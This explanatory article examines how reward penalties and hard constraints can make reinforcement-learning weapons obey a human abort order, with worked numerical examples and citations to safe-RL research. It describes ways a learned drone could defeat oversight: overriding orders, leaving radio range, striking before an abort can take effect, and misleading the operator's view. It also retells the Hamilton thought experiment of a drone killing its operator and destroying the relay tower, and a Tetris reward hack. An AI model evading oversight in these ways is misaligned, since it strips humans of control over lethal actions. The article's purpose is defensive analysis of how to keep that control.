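# Hard Constraints or Reward Penalties for Enforcing a Human Abort in Learned Military Systems

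## What is a human veto over a learned weapon system?

A human veto over a weapon system means that the system goes ahead with an attack unless a person stops it with an abort order, an instruction to end an attack that the system is planning or already carrying out. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at a vehicle, fire by themselves, but the crew can switch them off. Most loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, have an operator who can watch and intervene. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes both kinds of weapon.

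Engineers write the stop function of a conventional weapon by hand, specifying what the weapon does when the stop signal arrives. A weapon whose behaviour comes from reinforcement learning is harder to instruct, because its behaviour comes out of a training process that designers influence only indirectly. They have two main ways to make such a weapon obey an abort order. They can subtract a penalty from the system's reward whenever it commits an override, which means continuing the attack after it has received the order. This discourages overrides but leaves them possible. Or they can impose a hard constraint, a rule that removes overrides from the system's available actions however much reward they would earn, provided the constraint works as its designers intended.

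### How reinforcement learning produces behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, without being shown the correct action. It tries actions and receives a score after each, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. According to Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central idea is that the designer specifies the system's goal and leaves open how it should behave.

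The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Ding defines by five elements. The state describes the situation at one moment, which for an armed drone might include its position, speed, fuel, the objects in view and whether an abort order has arrived. The action is what the drone does next, such as turning, climbing, pointing the camera or releasing a weapon. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after the drone acts. The reward is a number the drone receives after each action, calculated with a formula the designer writes. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

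What the training changes is the policy, the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. In mathematical terms a policy assigns a probability to every available action in every state. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of all rewards from now on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

"Expected" means averaged over chance, since the same policy will meet different weather, targets and orders. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 adds about 9.0 to the return if it arrives after two steps and about 6.0 if it arrives after ten. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce what a reward adds. A penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward when a forbidden event occurs, so it is part of the same sum.

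The policy of a learned weapon system receives an abort order as one input among others, such as the fuel reading, and nothing about that input itself forces the policy to obey. After an order, the policy will tend towards whichever response earned more reward in training, whether that was breaking off or carrying on.

A Markov policy, the usual kind, depends only on the current state. If a radio message lasts a tenth of a second and leaves no trace in the state, it can influence the policy only for that long. The designer therefore has to store the order in the state as a lasting entry, such as "an abort is in force".

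The operator is part of what the field calls the environment, which by convention includes everything the policy cannot change at will. This covers the drone's own motors and the wind, as well as the person with the abort button, the ground antenna and the radio receiver. The policy's actions can still affect the operator, antenna and receiver, just as they affect the target.

### Veto and consent

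Under a veto, the system proceeds unless a human stops it, whereas under consent it waits for a human to approve. Human-factors researchers call these management by exception and management by consent. The robotic sentry guns that Boulanin and colleagues describe work by consent. The gun detects and tracks something, then passes control to a command centre, where a person decides whether to fire.

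Consent and a veto lead to different outcomes when the human sends no order. If the radio link fails halfway through an attack, a system that needs consent waits because it has received no approval, while a system subject to a veto continues because it has received no abort order. Stopping the attack therefore requires a working link only under a veto.

Speed is the main reason to accept that weakness. Boulanin and colleagues note that existing autonomous weapons typically act where the time between identifying a target and applying force is too short for a person, as in defence against incoming missiles, so nobody could approve each shot. A designer can reduce the weakness with a fail-safe. Some weapons already deactivate themselves, cancel the mission or self-destruct in situations outside their programming, and a designer could treat a lost link as one of these. The weapon would then need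 a working link to continue, which is somewhat closer to requiring consent.

Requiring human consent creates its own problem when the system learns, because a policy that earns reward only after approval gains from anything that makes approval more likely. Making a target look better than it is might work as well as finding a good one. Boulanin and colleagues also leave open whether approving or vetoing a machine-generated course of action is enough human engagement in the decision, which is an ethical question separate from what official rules on human control require.

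### The path of an abort order

According to Boulanin and colleagues, a supervisor can hold back an autonomous weapon only if she has time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. The mechanism is a chain of equipment.

StormBreaker, an American 250-pound glide bomb, shows much of that chain in a real weapon. *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)*, an entry by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) under the bomb's other name, describes an encrypted radio, called the weapon data link, that lets the attacking aircraft or a third party update the bomb after launch. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-53 StormBreaker (Small Diameter Bomb II)* gives the channels as UHF radio and Link 16, a military data network. According to DOT&E, the unit that launched the bomb or a controller who directs air strikes for troops on the ground can use the link to send new target data, change the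 target, track the bomb in flight and, if required, abort. DOT&E reports that flight tests have included a commanded abort, which shows that the chain can work but doesn't give a failure rate.

In a learned drone, the order would travel a similar route. The operator first has to notice a reason to stop, such as a bus pulling up beside the target, and she may well see it on a screen fed by the drone's own sensors. She then presses a control. The ground station encodes and encrypts the message, and a transmitter sends it. The drone's receiver picks up the message, checks that it is genuine and passes it to the software.

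The designer can have the software pass the abort order to the policy as an entry in the state, in which case its effect depends on how the policy learned to respond to that entry in training. Or the software can pass the order to a separate component, outside the policy, that blocks the release command. The last part of the chain is the actuator, the physical device that has to move or stay still. This could be the rack that holds the bomb, the fins that could steer it into empty ground, or the fuze that could stay unarmed.

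An abort order takes effect after a delay d, measured from the operator's press to the actuator's response. After the point of no return, T, an abort can no longer change the outcome, so an order given at time t works only if t + d comes before T. If the delay is two seconds and nothing can recall the bomb after release, any order given in the last two seconds before release comes too late.

### Four ways the veto can fail

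The most obvious failure is an override, in which the software registers the abort order and the drone attacks anyway. Designers can detect this easily because the log will have recorded the order being received before the weapon was released. That makes an override a natural event to penalize.

A veto also fails when the order never gets through. The drone might fly behind a ridge, go beyond radio range, swamp its own receiver with other transmissions, or damage the equipment at the other end of the link. None of these counts as an override, because the drone received no order. A drone that spent every attack out of contact would therefore log zero overrides, the same as a drone that obeyed every order. An enemy jammer can also cut contact, independently of the policy. In a learned system, however, the reward may favour losing contact, so that training makes it more frequent.

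The drone may also reach the point of no return before the order takes effect. This can happen even if the drone's calculations don't include the operator, because a discount factor below 1 makes an early reward worth more than a late one. In the example above, with γ = 0.95, striking after two steps instead of ten raises the value of the same target from 6.0 to 9.0 and gives the operator eight fewer steps to see the bus.

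The operator may also send no abort order because the system has given her a wrong picture of the attack. Suppose the policy controls the camera, or selects which detections to report and with what confidence. If runs with a certain camera angle happened to draw fewer abort orders, and so received more reward, training will favour that angle without any plan to deceive her, even if the angle drew fewer orders because it hid the street.

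People are not well placed to catch it. Boulanin and colleagues report that human attention is neither constant nor consistent, and that operators tend to monitor a system less closely the more reliable they believe it to be. Researchers call this automation bias. The risk is higher when one person controls several systems. Automation bias can also lead an operator to overlook the bus even when the screen is accurate, and an investigator who has only the record of orders will struggle to tell that case from one in which the screen was misleading.

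### Hamilton's thought experiment

People often first hear about this subject through a 2023 story. The story is a thought experiment, and the officer who told it withdrew his claim that it described a simulation.

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone whose task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human gave the final go or no-go. The drone earned points for destroying a site, but the operator sometimes refused permission, so in Hamilton's telling the drone killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, and it instead destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send orders. *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*, in The War Zone,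 quotes the passage at length.

On 2 June the Society added a notice saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023). Full Fact could not check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners might have run, but found no evidence that the incident occurred as Hamilton first described it. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disagreed, saying in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023) that he did not think it could have happened as described.

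The story is not evidence of how any real drone behaves, but it is a fair illustration of how little a penalty on one act covers. The trainers penalise killing the operator, so the drone destroys the tower instead, which also stops her orders from reaching it and carries no penalty. Each new penalty covers only an act that somebody has already thought of. If the trainers had also penalised attacks on the tower, the drone could still have flown behind a ridge, struck before the operator had time to object, or sent back a picture that gave her no reason to object.

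The story is also unclear about whether it describes consent or a veto. A human gives the final go or no-go, which sounds like consent. But under consent, the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator, because it could no longer get the approval it needs. Killing the operator helps the drone only if silence counts as permission, which makes the arrangement a veto. The War Zone also asked how the system got around the requirement for human input before a strike, if it had one.

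Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, told DefenseScoop that learning systems do surprising things mostly because they take their directions literally or find a hack in the reward. Rarely, he said, is it because they have understood their situation and turned on a controller. His example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. In both this case and that of the ruined tower, the unwelcome signal never arrives because the system has stopped the process that would have delivered it.

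### A drone with four numbers

A small invented example makes these failures easier to calculate with. Its numbers describe no real aircraft.

A drone has found a target and is within radio range of its operator. Destroying the target earns a reward of 10. With probability 0.3, an abort order arrives in time to matter. If the drone then breaks off, it earns nothing. If it attacks anyway, which is called an override, it earns 10 minus a penalty p. Before any order arrives, the drone can also leave radio range, after which no order can reach it. Leaving reduces its reward by 1 to account for fuel and time. The attack is short enough to ignore discounting, so γ = 1.

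| What the drone does | Return |
|---|---|
| Stays in range, receives no order, attacks | 10 |
| Stays in range, receives an abort order, breaks off | 0 |
| Stays in range, receives an abort order, attacks | 10 − p |
| Leaves range, attacks | 9 |

The designer wants the drone to stay in range and obey. A policy that always does so has an expected return of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The designer can make p as large as she likes, but p does not appear in the bottom row, which creates an incentive to leave radio range.

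By design, the system in this example earns a reward for destroying a target whether or not the operator wanted it destroyed. The operator gives an abort order because she knows something that the reward formula leaves out, such as the bus. If the formula included everything she knew, there would be much less need for a veto.

### Where the rule can live

Designers can put a rule against overrides in three places. One is the reward, where the rule is the penalty p, which the policy learns from as it does from any other part of the reward.

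Another is the training problem itself. A constrained Markov decision process is a learning problem that maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost under a limit. For the drone, the designer could count overrides as the cost and require fewer than one per thousand attacks on average. She would no longer have to guess how many points an override is worth, but a limit on the average still permits occasional overrides.

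A mechanism that acts during operation, after training, can also enforce the rule. An action mask gives forbidden actions zero probability before the policy chooses, so it cannot choose "release" while an abort is in force. A safety filter checks each command the policy chooses and changes or replaces the unsafe ones. Run-time assurance is a larger architecture in which a trusted monitor and a backup controller supervise an unverified main controller, and the backup takes over when the main one would break a rule.

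The War Zone raised this third option when it asked why Hamilton's drone would only lose points for attacking its own side. The designers could have blocked such attacks outright, for example with geofencing, a software boundary that the weapon cannot cross. A similar block on the drone's release command would work whatever the policy had learned about abort orders, as long as the abort order reached the component that does the blocking.

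## How large must a penalty be to make the system obey?

A penalty makes the drone obey only if it exceeds the reward for attacking. In the example with four numbers, a drone that has received an abort order gets 10 − p for attacking anyway and 0 for breaking off. A policy that maximises return therefore breaks off if p is above 10 and attacks if p is below 10. At exactly 10, both choices give the same return, so either is optimal. This assumes that training has found the best policy, which real training with large penalties often fails to do.

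The penalty needed depends on the reward for the target. Suppose the designer sets the penalty p at 11 and later gives a missile launcher a reward of 50. Overriding an abort to strike the launcher now earns 39, so the drone ignores the order. The penalty has to exceed the reward for the most valuable target the drone could meet, plus anything else it could earn by carrying on. Only the ratio of penalty to reward matters, since doubling every reward and every penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. A designer who raises the reward for one kind of target can therefore make the penalty too small without changing it.

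### When the order is in doubt

So far the drone's state has shown for certain that an abort is in force. Suppose instead that the radio receives a garbled message that has probability e of being an abort order. The trainer, working in a simulator, knows what the operator sent and subtracts p whenever the drone attacks against an actual abort order. The average reward is then 10 − ep for attacking and 0 for breaking off, so the best policy attacks whenever e is below 10/p. With p = 1,000, it attacks whenever e is below 1%, or below 10% if the target is worth 100 instead of 10.

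The designer could also cancel the reward for a target destroyed against orders, so that an override earns −p instead of 10 − p. Any penalty above zero is enough if the drone is certain of the order, but the change makes little difference when it is unsure. The drone attacks whenever e is below 10/(10 + p), so a penalty of 990 gives the same 1% threshold.

A finite penalty therefore sets how many targets are worth one override. How far the designer can reduce overrides without giving up targets depends on the drone's decoder. Suppose that the operator sends an abort order in 30% of missions, as before, and that the decoder mistakes one order in a hundred for noise. When the decoder reports nothing, the probability that an abort is in force is 0.003/0.703, or about 0.43%. With p = 1,000 the drone attacks in these cases, and three missions in every thousand end in an override. Once p passes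 about 2,343 the drone stops attacking altogether, including in the 70% of missions where the operator had no objection. No value of p makes it attack in those missions and also obey every order, because the drone cannot tell a missed order from no order. With p still at 1,000, a decoder that missed one order in ten thousand would cut overrides a hundredfold.

The drone might also be able to ask the operator for confirmation. Suppose that asking reduces the reward by 1, for time and fuel, and that the answer settles whether to attack. Asking then has a higher expected reward than attacking whenever e is above 1/(p − 10). For p = 1,000 this threshold is about 0.1%, so the drone asks when e is 0.43%. A larger penalty is useful here because it makes the drone check at lower levels of doubt instead of giving up the attack.

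*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a formal version of this choice. At each step the system either acts or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action only if the system has asked. Both players share one reward, which subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action and a small cost for each request and each act of oversight. The experiment used a small grid world with patches of lava, a penalty of 50, costs of 0.1 each, and a second learned policy in place of the human. The system learned to ask near the lava, and violations fell from about 15% to zero. A real veto should not be built this way, because the system must not choose when the human may intervene, but the game shows how a penalty can make asking worthwhile.

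The proof that a finite penalty is enough assumes that every unsafe policy breaks the rule by at least some margin η. A sufficient penalty is then the combined cost of asking and overseeing, divided by (1 − γ)η. With costs of 0.1 each and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty is 20/η, which is 40 for a margin of 0.5 and 2,000 for a margin of 0.01. If policies can break the rule with arbitrarily small probability, no positive η meets the condition, and the formula gives no finite penalty.

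### Making the penalty infinite

An infinite penalty does not solve the problem, because the drone would never attack. If p is infinite, 10/p is zero, so the drone attacks only if e is exactly zero. No real decoder is perfect, so e is always above zero.

*The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models under worst-case limits, derives the general condition by letting the penalty grow to infinity. If the best policy's value stays finite in that limit, the policy must give violations zero probability, because any positive probability multiplied by an infinite penalty is infinite. The value stays finite if some policy satisfies the rule and has a finite expected return. The drone has such a policy, since never attacking always satisfies the rule and earns 0.

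If the penalty is infinite and no policy can satisfy the rule with certainty, every policy scores minus infinity. For example, a fault in the bomb rack might have a one-in-a-billion chance of dropping the bomb after an abort order, whatever the software does. An obedient drone and a drone that ignored every order would then have the same score, so training would not favor the obedient one. A very large but finite penalty would still give the obedient drone a higher score.

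### The viability kernel

An override can also become unavoidable some time before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with two cars heading towards a pedestrian. One can still slow down in time, but the other is so close and fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once.

A drone that releases an unrecallable bomb while an abort is in force is like the second car. If failure means that the bomb hits the target against orders, it is still some seconds away, but the drone can no longer prevent it. A rule that forbids only the failure comes too late, because a drone can comply with it at every step until compliance becomes impossible.

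Control theorists handle this with the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can still avoid failure for all future time. With an abort in force, a drone is inside the kernel while its bomb is on the rack, but it leaves the kernel at the point of no return and is outside it once the bomb is falling.

### The "Safe Value Functions" theorem

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines when penalising failure gives the same behaviour as forbidding it. It compares a constrained problem, in which the designer looks for the policy with the highest return among those that never fail, with a penalised problem, in which she allows every policy but subtracts p from the reward on failure.

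Their answer assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the current state and action determine the next state. It also assumes that the reward has upper and lower limits, and that once the system leaves the viability kernel, it fails within a fixed number of steps, N, whatever it does. Finally, it assumes that the system starts inside the kernel and that failure ends the run. If the system can keep collecting reward after a failure, as a drone might by flying on to its next target, the result still holds but needs a larger penalty.

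Under these assumptions there is a finite number p\* such that, for any penalty above it, every optimal policy of the penalised problem avoids failure for ever and is also optimal for the constrained problem. The proof compares the best that can follow from leaving the kernel with the worst that can follow from staying. Four quantities go into it:

- R_U is the highest reward available in any state outside the kernel.
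- R_out is the highest reward for any action except one that keeps a viable system viable.
- R_in is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the system inside the kernel.
- V_min is the lowest return that the best safe policy gets from any state inside the kernel.

A system that has left can collect at most R_U per step for N + 1 steps. The penalty then arrives no later than step N, and discounting shrinks it to no less than pγ^N. Leaving is never worthwhile if

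R_out + γ [R_U (1 − γ^(N+1)) / (1 − γ) − pγ^N] < R_in + γV_min

Solving for p gives the sufficient penalty:

p\* = [R_U (1 − γ^(N+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min] / γ^N

To see the size of this number, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that R_U and R_out are 1 and R_in is 0, and let V_min be 0. With γ = 0.9 and failure within 10 steps, the first term in the bracket is 6.86 and the second is 1.11. Dividing their sum by 0.9¹⁰, which is 0.349, gives a sufficient penalty of about 23. The same calculation for other cases gives:

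| Failure follows within | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps (at once) | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 steps | 23 | 13 |
| 100 steps | 418,000 | 177 |

The sufficient penalty grows so quickly with the delay N because its formula divides by γ^N. If γ is 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away is discounted to almost nothing, so the designer has to make it enormous for it to affect the system's current decision. At that discount factor, the sufficient penalty for long delays doubles about every seven steps.

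Thomas and colleagues independently reached a similar result. They leave the system in the failure state, penalize it by C at every step from then on, and prove that C is large enough if it exceeds (r_max − r_min)/γ^N − r_max, where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards and N is the delay in steps. In the example with γ = 0.9, the penalties, discounted to the moment of failure, total about 19 for a 10-step delay and about 376,000 for a 100-step delay. The two proofs set up the penalty differently but give similar figures, which suggests that the growth comes from discounting a delayed failure rather than from the details of either formula. Thomas and colleagues also assume deterministic dynamics and a bounded time to failure, so their proof does not apply where those assumptions fail.

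### Why larger penalties do no harm

In the theorem's setting, a huge penalty can't make the drone timid, although it did when the abort order was in doubt. Once p is above p\*, an optimal policy that starts inside the kernel never fails, so it never incurs the penalty, and its return doesn't depend on the penalty's size. Raising p further lowers only the value of states outside the kernel, which the policy never visits. With a clear abort order, the drone therefore behaves the same at p = 11 as at p = 11 million.

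That is convenient because p\* is hard to calculate. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often lack the formula's inputs, such as the longest time to failure. Engineers can still guess high. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a smaller one may also work. In one worked example, the formula gives the smallest sufficient penalty. A robot on a shelf loses reward while it drives to the far end, gains reward while it falls, and receives the penalty when it hits the floor. By the paper's formula for this case, with a shelf five time units long and a discount time of one unit, the smallest sufficient penalty is about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit and about 295 if it lasts five.

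### Lowering the penalty the system needs

A designer can apply the penalty earlier instead of raising it. Where one unviable state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the first. For the bomb, that means applying the penalty at release instead of at impact. With γ = 0.9, this reduces the required penalty from 418,000 (the bottom row of the table) to 2.1 (the top row).

A discount factor closer to 1 also helps, as the right-hand column of the table shows. But it can backfire if the drone loses reward while behaving safely, for instance by burning fuel as it circles. The drone then gives more weight to a long series of small future losses, which lowers V_min and makes a quick failure more attractive by comparison.

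The size of the penalty needed also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for being at rest at its target position, any penalty above zero kept it safe. When they rewarded it for being near the target position at any speed, it could collect reward on a path that ended in failure, and the penalty had to reach 111 against a reward of 1 per step. With a reward function that subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to reach 136. The drone that receives 10 for destroying a target the operator has told it to leave alone resembles the second case, because the failure itself is rewarded. Cancelling that 10 after an abort order removes most of what the penalty has to outweigh.

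### What the theorem gives a defender of penalties

Under these assumptions, a large enough penalty makes a perfect optimiser obey the rule. The reward has an upper limit, so the penalty can exceed anything the system could gain by breaking the rule. Above that level, the penalised system and the constrained system have the same optimal behaviour. The common objection that penalties only discourage, and that a system offered enough reward will always break the rule, is therefore wrong for such an optimiser. Massiani and colleagues describe the constrained problem as an ordinary learning problem confined to the viability kernel, and a sufficient penalty keeps the optimal policy inside the same boundary. The designer doesn't need to know where the boundary lies to use a penalty, but a device that blocks actions at the boundary can't work without that information.

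The assumption of a bounded time to failure does not always hold in the smooth equations that control engineers normally use. In those equations, a system that starts just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail, so no finite N exists. Massiani and colleagues answer that real systems don't linger this way, even where the equations predict it. They are plainly right about a falling bomb.

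The restriction to deterministic systems is the more serious one for a weapon under a veto, because the operator's decision is a random input to the drone. Once a clear order has arrived, whether the drone obeys no longer depends on chance, and the theorem applies. But if failure also includes hitting the target after an order that arrives while the bomb is falling, every release carries some risk, and the only policy that never fails is one that never releases. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances, provided there are states where the system can stay safe whatever the disturbance does, which for this drone are the states with the bomb still on the rack.

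### When actions have uncertain results

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a penalty sufficient to make a system safe when its dynamics are random. Safety here means the lowest achievable probability of failure, which may be above zero. The penalty is the larger of the size of the worst ordinary reward and the gap between the highest and lowest reward multiplied by D and divided by C. D is the longest expected time to the end of a run. C, called controllability, is the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic task and falls towards 0 as chance has more influence on the outcome.

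Suppose rewards span a range of 1 and a run lasts at most 20 steps on average. If C is 1, the penalty is 20. If the safer of two policies lowers the chance of an override by only one percentage point, C is 0.01 and the penalty rises to 2,000. As with the broken message, when obedience makes only a small difference to the chance of an override, the penalty must be large for that difference to outweigh the reward.

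A penalty of this size can make the system obey and still be undesirable. The drone with the imperfect decoder, for example, reduces its probability of an override to zero by never attacking. The proof also covers only undiscounted tasks in which failure ends the run.

### When the designer accepts a small risk

If zero risk means a weapon that never fires, the designer has to allow some overrides, and the theorem no longer applies. Massiani and colleagues show this with a two-state counterexample. The system starts in a safe state, where one action earns 0 and keeps it there. The other action earns 1 and leads to failure, followed by the penalty. The discount factor is 0.1, and the designer permits a discounted risk of at most 0.01.

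Let θ be the probability that the policy picks the risky action. The discounted reward and the discounted risk both come to 0.1θ, so the best permitted policy has θ = 0.1. It takes the risk one time in ten. With a penalty in place of the limit, the return is

0.1θ (1 − 0.1p)

The best policy always takes the risk if p is below 10, because the bracket is positive, and never takes it if p is above 10, because the bracket is negative. At p = 10 the bracket is zero and every θ earns the same. The right policy, θ = 0.1, is then optimal, but so is the policy that always fails, so no penalty reliably produces the right one.

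The drone with the imperfect decoder has the same problem. If its commander will tolerate one override per thousand missions, the drone could meet that limit by attacking in a third of the missions in which the decoder reports nothing. But a penalty between 10 and 2,343 makes it attack in all of those missions, causing three overrides per thousand, and a larger penalty makes it attack in none. A constrained Markov decision process includes the limit in the learning problem itself, so its solution is the intermediate policy.

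The jump is sharp because the drone faces only one level of doubt. If messages arrived in every condition from clear to unreadable, raising p would gradually lower the cut-off for e, and the override rate would fall with it. The designer could then find a penalty that met the limit, but she would need to know how often each level of doubt occurs, and a jammer could change that suddenly.

### Smooth penalties and random policies

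A penalty can be a fixed amount for each override, but many optimisation methods use a smooth one, such as the square of the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit, because its slope changes gradually. That slope shrinks to zero at the limit, so a squared penalty barely discourages small violations. Let v be the fraction of abort orders that the drone overrides, and suppose each override earns 10. With a penalty of p per override, the return from overrides is (10 − p)v, which is highest at v = 0 once p exceeds 10. With a squared penalty, the return is 10v − (k/2)v², which is highest at v = 10/k for any k above 10. A coefficient of 1,000 leaves 1% of orders overridden and 10,000 leaves 0.1%, but no finite coefficient brings the rate to zero.

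The squared penalty has no slope at v = 0, so the first overrides incur almost no penalty, while each already earns a reward of 10. Some violation therefore always raises the total score, unless the reward also has no slope there. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses a squared penalty of this type to pull a policy back after a violation, but the pull disappears exactly at the limit. It therefore adds a separate multiplier, a penalty per unit of the constrained quantity, which the algorithm raises while violations continue and which still acts when the squared term has faded. Mathematicians call a penalty exact if some finite coefficient gives the constrained solution. The fixed amount per failure in *Safe Value Functions* is exact in this sense, but the squared penalty generally isn't.

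A popular family of training methods also prevents this exactness by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. The bonus has a weight called the temperature. The optimal policy then gives every action some probability, including forbidden ones. In the drone example with p = 20, the drone overrides about one order in 22,000 at a temperature of 1, and 27% of orders at a temperature of 10. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove that with such a bonus, a large enough penalty brings the policy as close as the designer likes to the constrained one, but no finite penalty makes them equal. They propose deploying only the most probable action in each state, which is safe once the penalty passes a finite threshold, again 10 for the drone.

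### What the designer counts as failure

The proofs concern policies that are optimal in every state. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so lowering its estimates outside the viability kernel can also distort those inside it. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani et al.) leaves open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

Even a perfect optimiser avoids only what the designer has listed as failure. If the list contains only overrides, the drone in the example still does best by leaving radio range (9, against 7 for staying and obeying), however large p is. The simulated satellite's failure set included loss of radio contact, which suggests a partial remedy. The designer would have to set a penalty for leaving range separately from p, and for the drone just over 2 would be enough to make staying and obeying the better policy.

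## What happens when systems are trained with large penalties?

A penalty that would make a perfect optimiser obey may not make a trained system obey. Training starts with a policy that acts more or less at random and adjusts it slightly after each batch of episodes, which are complete attempts at the task. The size of the penalty affects those adjustments long before the policy is close to optimal.

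### Learning not to attack

Early in training, the drone in the four-number example has not yet learned that the abort entry in its state matters, so it is as likely to attack with an order in force as without one. Orders arrive in 30% of missions, so an attack within radio range earns 10 − 0.3p on average. With p = 11 the average is 6.7, so training makes attacks more frequent, and the drone can learn the exception for abort orders later. If p is 1,000, the average falls to −290 and training makes all attacks rarer, including the ones the operator wants.

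Before the drone learns to tell whether it has been ordered to abort, its average return from attacking turns negative once p passes about 33, well below the penalties that were useful when the drone was unsure of its orders. If it stops attacking at this stage, it no longer collects the rewards of 10 from which it would learn that attacking is worthwhile when there is no abort order. It may settle on a return of 0, although staying in range and obeying would earn 7. Or it may discover that it can leave radio range and earn 9 whatever the penalty.

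*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) warns that low collision penalties can lead to reckless movement and high ones can discourage exploration, the trying out of actions. In one of the paper's mazes, a simulated agent earned 10 points for reaching a target and lost 10 for hitting a wall or falling into a hole. Standing still near the target for a whole episode lost it about 1 point. Trying for the target therefore scores better on average than standing still unless the agent crashes more than about 55% of the time. A penalty of 1,000 would lower that figure to about 1%. An untrained agent crashes far more often than that, so it would score better by standing still.

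Pham and colleagues kept the penalty at 10 and added movement constraints that a neural network had learned from 500 human demonstrations. The agent then earned higher rewards at the start of training, because it avoided most of the early collisions, and also at the end.

### Ball and spaceship tasks

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, compared a penalty with a safety layer, a kind of safety filter that changes an unsafe command as little as possible to make it safe. The policy steered a ball towards a moving target in two tasks and flew a spaceship to a fixed target in the other two. An episode ended if the ball left its region or the ship touched a wall.

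The penalty applied within a margin near the boundaries, and its size matched the task reward. It was −1 in the ball tasks, where the reward peaked at 1 per step, and −1,000 in the spaceship tasks, where reaching the target earned 1,000. The researchers tried six margin widths, from 0.08 to 0.23, in tasks that included a corridor one unit wide, and repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

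The penalised policies kept violating the boundaries at every margin, and the best margin differed between tasks. Policies with the safety layer had no violations in any of the ten runs on any of the four tasks. Compared with no penalty, the penalty improved results in the ball tasks but worsened them in the spaceship tasks, where it led to heavily negative returns. Only the policy with the safety layer learned to reach the target in the spaceship tasks.

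The spaceship result fits the exploration problem, but the comparison gave the layer an advantage. Dalal and colleagues had already trained the layer's model of the boundaries on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, while the penalised policy had to learn about them by violating them. The two penalties were also used on different tasks, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of raising the penalty on one task. Neither penalty was larger than the reward for success, and much larger ones were not tested.

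### The penalty in the value estimate

Many training algorithms keep a value estimate, a prediction of the return that the policy will get from each state. They use it to determine whether an action was better or worse than expected, and they train it by reducing its squared error. An unexpected penalty of 1,000 adds 10,000 times as much to that squared error as an unexpected reward of 10. The network making the predictions therefore adjusts mainly to the penalty and can miss the smaller differences in return between a good and a bad approach to the target.

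Rare penalties also make the estimate of an attack's value noisy. When the drone's decoder reports nothing, there is still a 0.43% chance that it has missed an abort order. With p = 1,000, an attack in this situation earns 5.7 on average, but almost every attack earns 10 and about one in 234 earns −990. After 100 attacks, the drone has most likely seen no override, so its average is 10. One override would bring the average to 0, and two would bring it to −10. The drone needs about 4,200 attacks to estimate the true average to within about one point. With p = 20, it would need only a handful for the same nominal precision.

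Some algorithms clip every reward to between −1 and 1 to avoid extreme values. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used one for the game Space Invaders in *Trial without Error*, and point out that clipping made it impossible to set a penalty larger than the system's total return. If the drone's rewards were clipped, it would earn 1 instead of 10 for attacking without an abort order, and −1 instead of −990 for overriding one. It would then attack whenever the chance of an abort order was below 50%. The designer had chosen p = 1,000 so that it would attack only when that chance was below 1%.

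Dividing every reward and penalty by 1,000 does not change the threshold. But the target is now worth only 0.01, and the learning algorithm still has to detect that reward next to a penalty a hundred times larger. Saunders and colleagues mention a method for learning values of very different sizes, but expect that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, will not always handle extreme outliers easily.

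### When abort orders are rare

If an abort order arrives in one episode out of 1,000, a training run of 100,000 episodes contains about 100 examples. The penalty applies only in those where the drone attacks anyway. If the algorithm adjusts the policy after every 256 episodes, 77% of its adjustments would be based on episodes with no abort order. The examples also have to cover every combination of distance, speed, weather and target in which the drone should obey.

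Dalal and colleagues note that a system has to violate a rule often enough for the bad result to affect its estimates for earlier decisions. As it learns to comply, it produces fewer violations to learn from. In the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, about one observation in 166 initially involved a forbidden move, but after 200,000 frames of training, around one in 100,000 did.

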